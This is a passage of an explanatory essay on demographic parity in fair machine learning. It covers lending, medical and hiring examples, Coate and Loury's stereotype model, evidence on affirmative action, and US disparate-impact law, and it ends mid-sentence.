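Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank that wants to help a group could maximise the group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, it would lend to 40% of group 1 if it could afford to. This policy is better than parity if the bank knows the outcome curve. A bank that doesn't know the curve could easily misjudge where it peaks, and would have to study what happens to its borrowers.

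In the doctoral thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) points out that most fairness criteria still apply to a single moment, although loans change people's repayment histories and so their future scores. Baumann also cites a 2020 result by Hu and Chen that enforcing equality between groups can make every group worse off.

### A drug with side effects

One chapter of Baumann's thesis, written with Corinna Hertweck, Michele Loi and Christoph Heitz, gives a medical example of this. A new drug improves the last year of life for people with terminal cancer, but causes severe side effects in some of them. The chapter measures the burden on each patient in disability-adjusted life years, where 1 means the loss of a year of full health. A patient who takes the drug without side effects has a burden of 0, an untreated patient has 0.4, and one with side effects has 0.8.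 If p is the chance of avoiding side effects, the expected burden of treatment is

0.8 × (1 − p),

which is less than 0.4 only if p is above 50%. For reasons of cost, the hospital also treats only patients above 50%, so its rule happens to be the best one for patients. Minority patients are more likely to have side effects because the clinical trials recruited an unrepresentative set of people. The hospital therefore treats a smaller share of them.

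Suppose each group has 100 patients. In the majority, 60 have an 80% chance of avoiding side effects and 40 have a 40% chance. In the minority, only 20 have an 80% chance and the other 80 have a 40% chance. The hospital treats 60 majority patients and 20 minority patients. To reach parity with the same number of treatments, it would have to treat 40 from each group. Both groups would then be worse off, because 20 majority patients would lose a treatment that would have reduced their expected burden from 0.4 to 0.16, and 20 minority patients would receive one that raises theirs from 0.4 to 0.48.

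No other way of reaching parity would help the minority either. Treating more than 20 minority patients would harm the additional ones, and treating fewer would withhold the drug from people who need it.

According to Baumann, the harm arises because parity treats a positive decision as equally valuable to everyone. Baumann proposes choosing a measure of benefit and then a principle for distributing it. One such principle, maximin, favours the rule that is best for the worst-off group. In this example, maximin would leave the hospital's decisions unchanged. That avoids the harm, but minority patients would still have worse prospects, and no rule for selecting patients can change that. Better trials might improve their prospects if they led to a safer dose or a different drug.

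The example depends heavily on how bad the side effects are. If they left patients with a burden of 0.3, everyone would be better off with the drug than without it, and the hospital would be refusing patients only to save money. Treating more minority patients would then help them. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022), an earlier version of the chapter, used the same figures for a drug that cured the cancer. That version is much less convincing, because the figures covered only one year and most people would presumably accept a bad year in return for a cure.

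### Choosing the wrong people

Dwork and colleagues based their objection to parity on three examples of what can go wrong when a firm is free to choose any members of a group.

"Fairness Through Awareness" gives an example of reduced utility in which one group's culture steers its most talented students towards science and engineering and its less talented students towards finance. In the rest of the population, the pattern is reversed. An organisation that wants talented people but knows nothing about the group's culture looks for a background in economics in both groups. It can select equal shares from each and still pass over the group's best candidates. It would choose better if it took group membership into account.

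A self-fulfilling prophecy can result when a firm deliberately selects unqualified members of a group so that it can justify discriminating against the group later. In the hiring example, the firm could hire 500 poor candidates from group 1, along with 500 good ones from group 0, and then point to its own records as proof that people from group 1 always fail. Dwork and colleagues mention a less malicious version, in which firms know that auditors will count how many minority candidates they interview. The firms invite enough of them but take less care to find the best ones, who might have competed well for the job. (Such records can also damage a group's reputation.)

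Their remaining example is subset targeting, in which an advertiser shows an advert to equal shares of two groups but chooses people likely to be interested from one group and people unlikely to be interested from the other. If 1,000 people in each group see the advert, and 30% of one group and 3% of the other click on it, then 91% of those who click are from the first group. The advertiser has satisfied parity in who sees the advert but not in who responds. Parity for a whole group also does not imply parity for its subgroups. A firm could hire equal shares of men and women while hiring no Black women.

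These examples show that parity is not enough for fairness, but not that it is harmful when a firm chooses carefully. A firm that wants good workers has its own reasons to pick the best people from each group. The danger is greatest when the firm cares more about passing an audit than about whom it hires, or knows too little about one group to judge its members well.

Dwork and colleagues' method of "fair affirmative action" is meant to prevent such abuses by combining parity with similar treatment inside each group. It matches each member of the protected group with the most similar people possible in the rest of the population, provided that the matches cover the rest of the population evenly and that similar members of the protected group get similar matches. The method then makes decisions about the rest of the population, treating similar people similarly, and gives each member of the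 protected group the same chances as their matches. A firm that used it could not single out the unqualified members of a group. But the firm would need a good measure of how similar two people are, which Dwork and colleagues consider one of the most challenging parts of their approach.

They also show that treating similar people similarly, without requiring parity, can leave a group open to discrimination. Suppose 90% of a minority have low credit scores, compared with 10% of everyone else. A lender who dislikes the minority could show everyone with a low score a hostile message instead of an ordinary loan offer. People with similar scores would receive the same treatment, but the lender would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of other people, a disparity that parity would forbid.

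### Short-haired women

Some programs use the protected attribute when learning a rule, but not when applying the rule to new people. The aim is to achieve parity without openly treating anyone differently because of their group. *Does mitigating ML’s impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) uses a simulation to show how this can hurt members of the group the rule is meant to favour.

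The simulation covers 2,000 invented job applicants. Past employers had hired on experience alone, and men averaged about 11 years of it, compared with 5 for women. The data also included hair length, which had played no part in hiring, but women tended to have longer hair. An ordinary model matched the past decisions 96% of the time and selected women at 26% of the rate for men. A standard method for imposing parity raised women's selection rate to 105% of men's, but accuracy fell to 74%.

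The method did this by favoring applicants with long hair, which was the best remaining clue to an applicant's sex. Several women with at least 12 years of experience would have been hired under the ordinary rule but were rejected because their hair was short. Some men with less experience were hired because their hair was long.

Few employers would record hair length, so Lipton and colleagues repeated the test with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates. To imitate past discrimination, they changed a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections in the data. They then applied the same method to half of the applicants. The constraint turned 43 admissions into rejections, five of them for women. These five women had interests, countries of origin or other characteristics more common among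 men. Five is a small number, and the discrimination was artificial, but the test shows that the problem can arise with ordinary features that predict sex only weakly.

The remedy is to use the attribute openly and set a separate threshold for each group. The ranking within each group then stays the same, so a short-haired woman with 12 years of experience stays ahead of a long-haired woman with five. The firm can also lower the threshold for women without rejecting any woman it would otherwise have hired. In the admissions data, the method that hid the attribute never raised women's selection rate above 77.6% of men's. Separate thresholds achieved nearly full parity, with an error rate less than one percentage point higher.

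So the harm to short-haired women comes from hiding the attribute, which parity does not require. But many people object to the alternative, separate thresholds for each group, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits them for American employment tests.

### Levelling down

The firm could reach parity by hiring 400 people from each group and leaving 200 jobs empty. Compared with the perfect predictor, it would turn away 200 good candidates from group 0 and hire no more people from group 1. This would satisfy the parity equation just as well as hiring 600 from each group.

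Philosophers call this levelling down, and it has been a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake since Derek Parfit's work in the 1990s. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fairness methods for machine learning level down by default. The methods are designed only to close a gap, so hurting the better-off group counts as much as helping the worse-off one. In their experiment on the Adult income data, the advantaged group's selection rate kept falling as they enforced parity more strictly.

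Under parity, the thresholds that minimise error usually lower one group's selection rate as well as raising the other's. In the lending example with equally large groups, the bank reached parity by cutting its lending rate for group 0 from 90% to 40% and raising its rate for group 1 from 20% to 40%. For every 1,000 people in each group, 500 in group 0 lost a loan and 200 in group 1 gained one.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also tested a minimum selection rate, which requires

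P(D=1 | A=a) ≥ k, for every group a.

As k increased, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose until it matched the advantaged group's, after which both rose together. The rule therefore reached parity without lowering either group's rate. The rates come from the training data, so the experiment illustrates what the two constraints require better than how they would work on new people.

The objection is especially serious in medicine. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) discusses systems that perform worse for children than for adults. Making the system worse for adults would close the gap without helping any children. The paper recommends comparing any fairness method with this trivial solution, and regards levelling down as an unsolved problem. The paper is about diagnostic accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to selection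 rates when selection is a benefit.

Levelling down is easier to avoid when places are not scarce. A firm with exactly 1,000 jobs cannot hire more people from group 1 without hiring fewer from group 0. But this transfers jobs from one group to the other, while the levelling-down objection concerns losses that benefit nobody. Not every loss to the better-off group is regrettable, either. If managers have overrated 100 weak workers in group 0, selecting fewer people from that group may correct a mistake.

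Raising everyone's selection rate can also do harm. In the hiring example, a minimum selection rate of 60% would mean hiring 200 people from group 1 who would do the job badly. In the lending example, a minimum of 90% would lower group 1's average credit score by 6.8 points, whatever the groups' sizes. Minimum selection rates are a good answer to levelling down only if the additional people benefit from being selected. Where they might not, it would make more sense to set a minimum level of benefit, which Baumann lists as a possible principle of distribution.

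### When the tool widens the gap

Attempts to impose parity sometimes fail to reduce the gap between groups. In Lipton and colleagues' tests on five public datasets, the method that hid the attribute made the ratio of selection rates slightly worse in two. Narla tried a threshold-setting tool on eight tasks, ranging from criminal justice to education. It also failed to reduce the gap in three of the four cases where the groups were already nearly equal.

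| Task and groups | Model | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm loans, by type of business | Logistic regression | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Farm loans, by type of business | Gradient boosting | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Consumer loans, by income | Logistic regression | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Consumer loans, by income | Gradient boosting | 2.4 | 1.8 |

This is weak evidence that parity backfires when groups are nearly equal. None of the four cases compares people by race or sex, and one of the three increases is only a tenth of a point. The other two come from models of farm loans, where the groups are partnerships, corporations and other kinds of business.

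Even the largest increase is open to doubt. Before the constraint, the gradient boosting model predicted default for about 2% of each type of business, so the gap could hardly have been large. Afterwards it predicted default for 16% to 19%. The ratio of the rates for partnerships and corporations moved from 0.65 to 1.04, so by that measure the change looks like an improvement for those two groups.

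The tool also widened the gap in five cases where it was already large, but these failures largely disappear when the tests are adjusted. Four involved tiny groups. The criminal justice test, for example, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and Narla's measure compared the groups with the highest and lowest rates, so a decision about one person could determine the result. When Narla left out groups of fewer than 30 people, the gap shrank in all four cases. In the fifth, the tool's thresholds were set using records that the model had nearly memorised, and the gap rose from 23.5 points to 36.3. With thresholds set using other records, it fell from 23.5 points to 0.7.

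More worryingly, a model can be brought close to parity in a way that could hurt poor borrowers. Before the constraint, the gradient boosting model of consumer loans flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. The tool reduced this ratio to 0.97 by flagging about 40% of borrowers at every level of income, up from less than 4%, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. A lender that refused everyone the model flagged would refuse poor borrowers about ten times as often as before.

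Parity may not have caused all of this. The tool also changed the model's objective from ordinary accuracy to the average of its accuracy on defaulters and its accuracy on people who repay. When defaults are uncommon, that objective alone leads a model to predict more of them, and Narla did not test it without parity. Still, an auditor who saw only the ratio of 0.97 would have concluded that poor borrowers were better off.

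## What does parity do to skills and stereotypes over time?

The base rates of 60% and 40% have been fixed so far, but a hiring rule can change them, because people decide whether to train for a job partly by looking at who gets hired. The lending model described earlier followed credit scores for a single step, whereas skills can respond to a hiring rule over many years.

If employers expect few members of a group to be skilled, they will demand stronger proof of skill from each one. Training then rewards members of that group less, so fewer of them train, and the employers turn out to be right. The economist Kenneth Arrow described such self-confirming beliefs in the 1970s. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, asked whether affirmative action would end such beliefs. By affirmative action they meant a rule that employers must give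 better jobs to both groups at the same rate, which is parity.

### A stereotype that makes itself true

In the model, workers first decide whether to pay for training. They then take a test that imperfectly shows whether they trained. Employers see each worker's test result and group, then decide who gets a good job. Only trained workers do the job well, so a group's base rate is the share of its members who trained.

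These numbers fit an example in the paper. Training costs each worker between $0 and $10,000, spread evenly over that range in both groups. A good job is worth $7,000 to any worker who gets it. An employer gains $20,000 by giving the job to a trained worker and loses $30,000 by giving it to an untrained one, so it breaks even on someone with a 60% chance of being trained. Of the workers who trained, 70% pass the test and 30% get an unclear result. Of those who did not, 80% fail and 20% get an unclear result.

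Employers hire everyone who passes and reject everyone who fails. What they do with an unclear result depends on what they believe about the group. If they expect a share π of the group to be trained, the chance that someone with an unclear result is trained is

0.3π / (0.3π + 0.2(1 − π)).

This reaches 60% when π is 50%, so employers give a group the benefit of the doubt if they expect at least half of its members to be trained.

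A worker trains if the cost is less than

$7,000 × (chance of the job if trained − chance if untrained).

Two beliefs confirm themselves. Suppose employers are optimistic about group 0 and pessimistic about group 1.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| What employers do with an unclear result | Hire | Reject |
| Chance of the job if trained | 100% | 70% |
| Chance of the job if untrained | 20% | 0% |
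| What training is worth | $5,600 | $4,900 |
| Share who train | 56% | 49% |
| Selection rate | 65% | 34% |

Employers expected more than half of group 0 and fewer than half of group 1 to train, and they were right about both. Small errors in their judgement would not change either outcome. Yet the groups started out identical, and if employers had been optimistic about both, 56% of each would have trained.

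This complicates the irrelevance condition. The attribute is relevant only because employers treat it as relevant, but an auditor with perfect records would still find it relevant and rule parity out, because base rates differ between groups and a worker's group helps to interpret an unclear result.

The inequality also hurts employers, who would earn more if more of group 1 trained. No single employer can get more of them to train by changing its own rule, because workers don't know which employer they will meet. *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (2024) extends the model to a firm that can influence the whole market and anticipates how workers will respond. Under certain assumptions, such a firm can move the market to the equal outcome and has an incentive to do so.

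Employers could also end this stereotype by ignoring group membership, since equal treatment would give both groups the same reason to train. Coate and Loury set that remedy aside because to enforce it, a regulator would have to see everything the employer knew about each worker, whereas checking parity takes only the selection rates.

### What happens when employers must hire at equal rates

Suppose group 1 is 5% of the workforce and employers must now select the same share of each group. They could close the gap by hiring more people from group 1 or by turning away people from group 0 with unclear test results, each of whom is worth about $2,800 to them on average. Among 10,000 workers, for each percentage point of the gap, employers would lose $150,000 by hiring five people from group 1 who failed the test, or about $267,000 by turning away 95 people from group 0, so they hire the five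 from group 1.

To reach group 0's selection rate of 65%, employers hire everyone in group 1 with an unclear result and about 14% of those who fail. An untrained member of group 1 now has a 31% chance of a good job. This lowers the value of training to about $4,830, so slightly fewer people train. Employers then have to hire more of those who fail, which reduces the value of training further. The share of group 1 that trains falls from 49% to 44% and stays there.

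Coate and Loury call this a "patronizing" equilibrium. Parity holds, but the stereotype is worse than before and still accurate. Among hires, 86% of group 0 are trained, compared with 68% of group 1. If the government withdrew the requirement, employers would again reject unclear results from group 1, whose selection rate would fall back to 34%.

With slightly different numbers, parity ends the stereotype. Suppose a good job is worth $5,500 to a worker, and an employer gains $30,000 from a trained worker and loses $30,000 on an untrained one. Employers then give a group the benefit of the doubt if they expect at least 40% of its members to be trained.

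| Share who train | Job worth $7,000 | Job worth $5,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 56% | 44% |
| Group 1 before parity | 49% | 38.5% |
| Group 1 after one round | 48.3% | 40.1% |
| Group 1 after two rounds | 47.7% | 41.1% |
| Group 1 eventually | 44% | 44% |

In the right-hand column, the groups end up equal. Employers would then treat them alike without being told to, so a temporary requirement would produce a permanent gain.

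### What decides between the two outcomes

Lowering the bar for a group directly raises its selection rate, but fewer members may then train, which leaves fewer who can pass the test. If the direct effect is always stronger, a lower bar always means a higher selection rate. Two groups with equal selection rates must then face the same bar, so they train at the same rate and no stereotype can persist. If the effect on training is stronger over some range of bars, two different bars can produce the same selection rate, and employers can satisfy parity while continuing to expect less of one group.

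As a rule of thumb, parity will end the stereotype if the test reveals little about who trained, or if training costs the average worker more than it could ever be worth to them. In the example, training costs $5,000 on average. Parity fails with the better-paid job, where training is worth up to $5,600, but works with the other, where it is worth at most $4,400. Coate and Loury, who offer this rule, also proved that the bad outcome can occur under much more general assumptions than the simple three-result test, if the disadvantaged group is a small enough part of the workforce.

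The size of group 1 matters because employers lose little by hiring unqualified people from a small group. In the example with the $7,000 job, the threshold is about 9% of the workforce. If group 1 were 20%, employers would instead turn away some people from group 0 with unclear results. They would give members of group 1 the benefit of the doubt without hiring anyone who failed, and both groups would end up at 56%. But a larger group does not guarantee a good outcome in general. Coate and Loury warn that parity can also equalise beliefs by lowering what employers expect of the favoured group, which may leave everyone worse off.

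Parity can widen a skill gap even without a stereotype. Suppose worse schools make training harder for group 1, so its base rate is lower. If the bar is already so low that lowering it further discourages training, even a modest push towards equal selection rates will reduce training in group 1 and increase it in group 0. If the bar is high, the same push will narrow the gap.

Coate and Loury generally prefer to pay disadvantaged workers a bonus for getting good jobs. This makes training more valuable whatever standard employers set, whereas paying employers to hire these workers encourages employers to lower the standard. In the example with the $7,000 job, a $200 bonus would persuade 50.4% of group 1 to train. Employers would then start to hire people with unclear results, and training would remain at 56% after the bonus ended. A bonus this small works only because employers were already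 close to hiring members of group 1 with unclear results. But if employers distrust a group so much that they give none of its members good jobs, nobody in it would train for a bonus they never expected to receive. Coate and Loury think parity may then be the only way to make progress.

Real people may not respond to a lower bar as the model predicts. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, had people play the roles in a laboratory. They easily reproduced the good outcome but not the patronizing one, because participants invested more than the theory predicted. Carlin, Kidd and Pot attribute this to a certainty effect, the tendency to put extra value on a sure thing. In the example above, training guarantees a member of group 1 a good job under parity, while not training leaves it to chance. The experiment is a reason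 to doubt that the patronizing outcome is as likely as the good one, though choices in a laboratory game are weak evidence of how people decide about years of schooling.

The model also keeps wages fixed. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of the economic theory, points out that the two groups' interests therefore do not conflict. Group 1 could move to the better outcome without affecting group 0. In later models, one group's wages depend on what the other does, so group 0 might lose from that move.

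### Parity at the entry level

*A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, workers start in an entry-level market and later move to a permanent one. Parity applies only in the entry-level market. Employers in the permanent market are free to hire based on each worker's record of good and bad results.

In Hu and Chen's model, the two groups have the same distribution of natural ability. A group's reputation is the share of its members who have recently done well at work. Training costs more for members of a group with a worse reputation, which is meant to represent unequal access to resources. Fewer of them therefore become qualified, and the group's reputation stays low.

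Ignoring group membership does not break this cycle. If employers require the same amount of training from everyone, a member of the disadvantaged group needs more ability to meet that requirement. Fewer of them qualify, and the group's reputation may never recover. Under parity, employers hire the same share of each group, so they have to accept less training from the disadvantaged one. The most able people in each group find training easiest, so the people hired from both groups are equally able. Any remaining difference in performance comes from the difference in training.

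Hu and Chen prove that this difference shrinks with every round. If each round left 80% of the difference, for example, a 20-point difference would fall below 7 points after five rounds. As the reputations converge, training costs converge too, and eventually parity no longer constrains anyone.

| | Coate and Loury | Hu and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | Same in both groups | Higher for the group with the worse reputation |
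| What employers see | A noisy test result | How much each worker trained |
| Hiring that ignores groups | Ends the stereotype | Can preserve the gap |
| Parity | Can end the stereotype or make it worse | Leads to equal outcomes |

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what employers can see. In Hu and Chen's model, nobody gets an entry-level job without doing the required training, so even a lowered requirement still has to be met. In Coate and Loury's model, untrained people can be hired, and lowering the hiring standard makes it easier for them. Parity is therefore safer where employers can verify that people have completed a course or an apprenticeship than where they rely on interviews.

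Hu and Chen's proof also requires that a one-point difference in reputation lead to at most a one-point difference in the share of workers who are qualified. They assert this without showing that training costs keep the effect that small, and if the effect were much stronger, the gap might not close.

Hu and Chen also show that the equal outcome can leave some people better off and nobody worse off, but only if employers want more skilled workers than they can find. In that case, the members of the advantaged group who lose entry-level jobs would not have got permanent ones anyway. Hu and Chen do not promise fairness before that outcome is reached, and they accept that other policies, such as subsidies for education, might achieve the same result. In an earlier version, *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market* (2017), they explicitly adopt Friedler and colleagues' assumption that "we're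 all equal". Their result therefore assumes equal potential, as does Coate and Loury's main result, so neither could persuade someone who doubts that assumption.

### Short-run and long-run effects in a simulation

In *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints*, Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh (2025) studied parity when a firm interviews candidates one at a time and pays for each interview. They simulated 60 candidates, half from each group, for up to 20 jobs. Both groups were equally good on average, but interviews undervalued the disadvantaged group. At a bias factor of 0.7, for instance, a disadvantaged candidate worth 40 appeared to be worth 28.

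At that level of bias, the unconstrained firm hired about ten more people from the advantaged group than from the other. Parity removed this difference. It reduced the firm's gains by less than 6% when they were measured by how good the candidates had seemed at interview. Aminian and colleagues call this reduction the short-term effect. When measured by the candidates' actual quality, the firm's gains increased under parity, and the increase was larger when the bias was worse.

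But when the bias was severe, a firm under strict parity sometimes left jobs empty because too few candidates from the disadvantaged group seemed worth hiring. A minimum share below one half for that group avoided some of this loss.

In the simulation, "long-term" means the point at which true quality is revealed. Nobody learns or decides whether to train, and the firm never corrects its view of the disadvantaged group. The study therefore supports parity as a correction for biased measurements of equally able groups, as the irrelevance condition would allow, but it cannot show whether parity encourages or discourages skill.

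### Are beneficiaries mismatched?

Affirmative action in American universities offers some evidence about real people. Like parity, it raised the selection rate of disadvantaged groups, but universities did not generally aim for equal rates.

A common objection to affirmative action is that it places students where they cannot keep up. Economists call this the mismatch hypothesis and usually credit it to the legal scholar Richard Sander, who wrote about it in 2004, though the economist Thomas Sowell had made a similar argument in 1972. It holds that students with modest grades learn more among similar students than at a famous university, where they may abandon a demanding subject or drop out. *The long-run impacts of banning affirmative action in US higher education* (Antman, Duncan and Lovenheim, 2024) describes the evidence as mixed. The hypothesis is hard to test partly because a university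 has few students who resemble the beneficiaries but received no preference.

California provided a test when voters passed Proposition 209, which ended race-based admissions at the state's public universities from 1998. In 1994 and 1995, before the ban, Berkeley's admission rate for Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants in a middle range of grades and test scores was 80 percentage points higher than its rate for other applicants with the same grades and scores.

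*Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209* (Bleemer, 2021) links everyone who applied to the University of California as a freshman between 1994 and 2002 to national college records and Californian wages. It compares the change in outcomes for minority applicants with the change for white and Asian applicants who had similar grades, scores and high schools, so any trend that affected both groups equally cancels out.

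After the ban, minority applicants were 7.6 percentage points less likely to enrol at the three most selective campuses, and many moved to less selective colleges. Among those in the lowest quarter by grades and scores, the share who earned a bachelor's degree fell by 4.3 points. Across all minority applicants, the share with science and engineering degrees fell by 1.0 point, the share with graduate degrees fell by 1.3 points, and average wages between the ages of 24 and 34 fell by 5%. These outcomes should have improved if the applicants had been mismatched before the ban.

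These results are strong evidence against mismatch as a general rule, but they are not uniform. The change in bachelor's degrees across all minority applicants was too small to distinguish from zero. The fall in wages came from Hispanic applicants, and Bleemer found no evidence that wages fell among Black applicants. Up to a fifth of the measured differences could reflect gains by white and Asian applicants who took the vacated places. Those gains were probably small, since white and Asian applicants who narrowly missed admission to Berkeley before the ban did about as well as those who narrowly got in.

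*Affirmative action and university fit* reports that minority graduation rates in the University of California rose by 4.35 points after the ban, which seems to be the opposite result. But it attributes only 18% of this increase, or about 0.8 points, to a better match between students and campuses. Graduation rates within a university can also rise because its weaker applicants have gone elsewhere. Bleemer followed applicants wherever they enrolled, so Bleemer's results are the better guide to what happened to people who lost a place.

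Antman and colleagues examined affirmative action bans in Texas, California, Washington and Florida, using census data on people born in each state. Hispanic women became 4 percentage points less likely to complete college and earned 8.1% less. Some estimates suggest that the bans improved Black men's earnings and employment, as the mismatch hypothesis predicts, but these estimates are imprecise. The effects also varied by state, and Hispanic women's earnings did not fall in Texas. Mismatch may therefore occur for some people even if it is not the usual result.

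The mismatch debate is about how people fare after selection, while Coate and Loury's concern is whether they prepare beforehand. Antman and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Antonovics and Backes, which found little evidence that bans changed students' effort before college or where they applied. If a lower bar had seriously discouraged work at school, removing it should have increased effort. Bleemer, however, found that the University of California received about 250 fewer applications from Black students and 900 fewer from Hispanic students each year, and that it would probably have admitted almost 80% of these students to at least one campus.

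The California results support giving places to people with potential when training comes with the place. A university can teach students who arrive less prepared, but the firm in the hiring example needs people who can already do the job, so none of this evidence shows what parity would do in a firm.

### Women leaders in Indian villages

The best evidence on stereotypes comes from India, where a 1993 constitutional amendment reserved a third of village council leadership posts for women. In West Bengal, officials chose the villages at random, so researchers could compare villages that had to have a woman leader with the others.

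The economist Lori Beaman and colleagues reported in 2009 that men who had experienced a woman leader no longer rated women as less effective leaders than men. They still preferred male leaders, but after two rounds of reservation, women were more likely to stand for and win unreserved posts. In 2012, Beaman and colleagues reported that two rounds had also narrowed the gap between parents' ambitions for their sons and daughters by about a quarter and closed the gap between boys and girls in educational attainment. Job opportunities for young women had not changed, so the girls were probably responding to the leaders' example.

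Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the American studies. It shows that a quota can weaken a stereotype and encourage members of the group to acquire skills. But reserving a third of posts is not parity, and it doesn't involve selectors lowering the bar on a test. The villagers also had little experience of women leaders, so their beliefs could be mistaken, and seeing women govern could correct them. The employers in Coate and Loury's model have plenty of experience and accurate beliefs, so seeing more workers from group 1 wouldn't change those beliefs unless more of those workers had trained.

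## How do the law and working systems use parity?

The quotas in Sweden and India reserved places for women in advance. American employment law treats unequal selection rates as a reason to ask the employer for an explanation, but it does not require equal rates. It separately limits what the employer may do to make the rates equal.

### How a disparate-impact case works

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the ban also covers requirements that apply to everyone but exclude one group more than another without good reason, even if the employer intended no discrimination. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had required a high-school diploma for its better jobs, although people without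 one were already doing those jobs well. In that state, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department lawyers who advise the rest of the government, describes the steps such a case now follows.

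The challenger first has to show that a particular practice causes unequal selection rates. The usual starting point is the four-fifths guideline, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. An investigator divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and generally counts a result below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. For the diploma requirement, the ratio is 12/34, or 0.35.

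The 0.8 line is only a rule of thumb. If a small firm hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about half the time. If a large firm hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The Guidelines therefore allow investigators to disregard a low ratio based on small numbers, and to act on a ratio above 0.8 if the gap is statistically and practically significant.

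The employer then has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Under the Guidelines, this usually means a validation study showing that test scores correlate with performance, that the test samples the work itself, or that it measures a trait the job needs. If the employer succeeds, the challenger can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that works equally well and has a smaller gap.

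Parity in final outcomes does not defend an employer against a claim that one step of the process discriminates. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), state employees had to pass a written test before the state would consider them for promotion. Of 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%), a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 11 of the Black candidates (23%) and 35 of the white ones (14%). Although the final rates favoured Black candidates, the Supreme Court let the challenge to the test go ahead because Title VII protects individuals, and promoting other Black candidates did not help the 22 who had failed.

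### Relevance of the criterion, relevance of the group

In this sequence, a lack of parity is a warning sign, and evidence that the *criterion* is relevant to the job can rebut it. This test resembles the irrelevance condition, but that condition concerns whether the *protected attribute* is relevant, and one can be relevant when the other is not.

Alabama once required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. This excluded about 41% of women and fewer than 1% of men, so women's pass rate was about 0.59 times men's. The state said that the job needed strength. Men are stronger on average, so sex is relevant to that target, and the irrelevance condition would rule out parity. But the state offered no evidence that height and weight measured the strength a guard needs, and in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) the Supreme Court ruled against the requirement.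 The ruling did not require Alabama to hire equal shares of men and women. The Court suggested testing strength directly, which might well have left a large gap between the pass rates of men and women.

The law can also accept a gap where the irrelevance condition would allow parity. In an earlier example, two equally able groups took a written test in group 1's second language, and 500 people passed in group 0 and 300 in group 1. With strong evidence of equal base rates, the firm could impose parity under the irrelevance condition. In court, the firm would have to explain the ratio of 0.6, and it would have a good explanation, since everyone who passes can do the job. It would lose only if the challenger could point to an alternative, such as a spoken test, that worked equally well.

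The burden of proof differs too. The irrelevance condition places it on whoever wants parity. Under the 1991 Act, once the challenger has shown that a practice causes a gap, the employer has to prove that the practice is relevant.

### When closing a gap is itself discrimination

In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion exams to its firefighters. On the exam for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The Black and Hispanic pass rates were 0.54 and 0.34 times the white rate. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit.

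Firefighters who had passed, nearly all of them white, sued the city, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city had acted because of race, which it could do only if it had a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. The low ratios did not meet that standard, because the exams were job-related and the city had no strong evidence of an equally good alternative.

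*Ricci* makes parity hard to defend in the hiring example if the two groups are races. The firm would have to explain the perfect predictor's ratio of 0.67, but it could do so completely, and no alternative could identify better workers. The firm would therefore have no good reason to fear losing a suit, so moving 100 jobs to group 1 because of race would probably be unlawful. But the Supreme Court allowed some voluntary affirmative-action plans in 1979 and 1987, and those rulings still stand. The government long read them as permitting temporary, flexible plans that remedied discrimination or addressed imbalances in traditionally segregated jobs, according to *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Husch Blackwell.

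*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) set a similar limit for universities. The Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It objected, among other things, to signs of racial balancing. For example, the Black share of Harvard's admitted students had stayed between 10.0% and 11.7% for a decade. A university that aimed for equal admission rates by race would face the same objection. The ruling does not directly govern private hiring, although Justice Gorsuch noted in a concurrence that Title VII is worded similarly to the law on federally funded universities.

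The clearest case of different treatment is a separate threshold for each group, which the 1991 Act bans for employment tests. A model that does the equivalent internally may also be unlawful. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to recognise facial features in photographs, such as a smile, and penalised the parity gap during training. In 71 of 72 combinations of task and protected attribute, a heavier penalty was associated with more accurate prediction of the attribute from the network's internal state. In one case, a person's sex could be predicted with 98% accuracy.

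They then built a network that uses the attribute deliberately. It calculates a score for the task, f(x), and a guess at the person's sex, g(x), and selects everyone for whom

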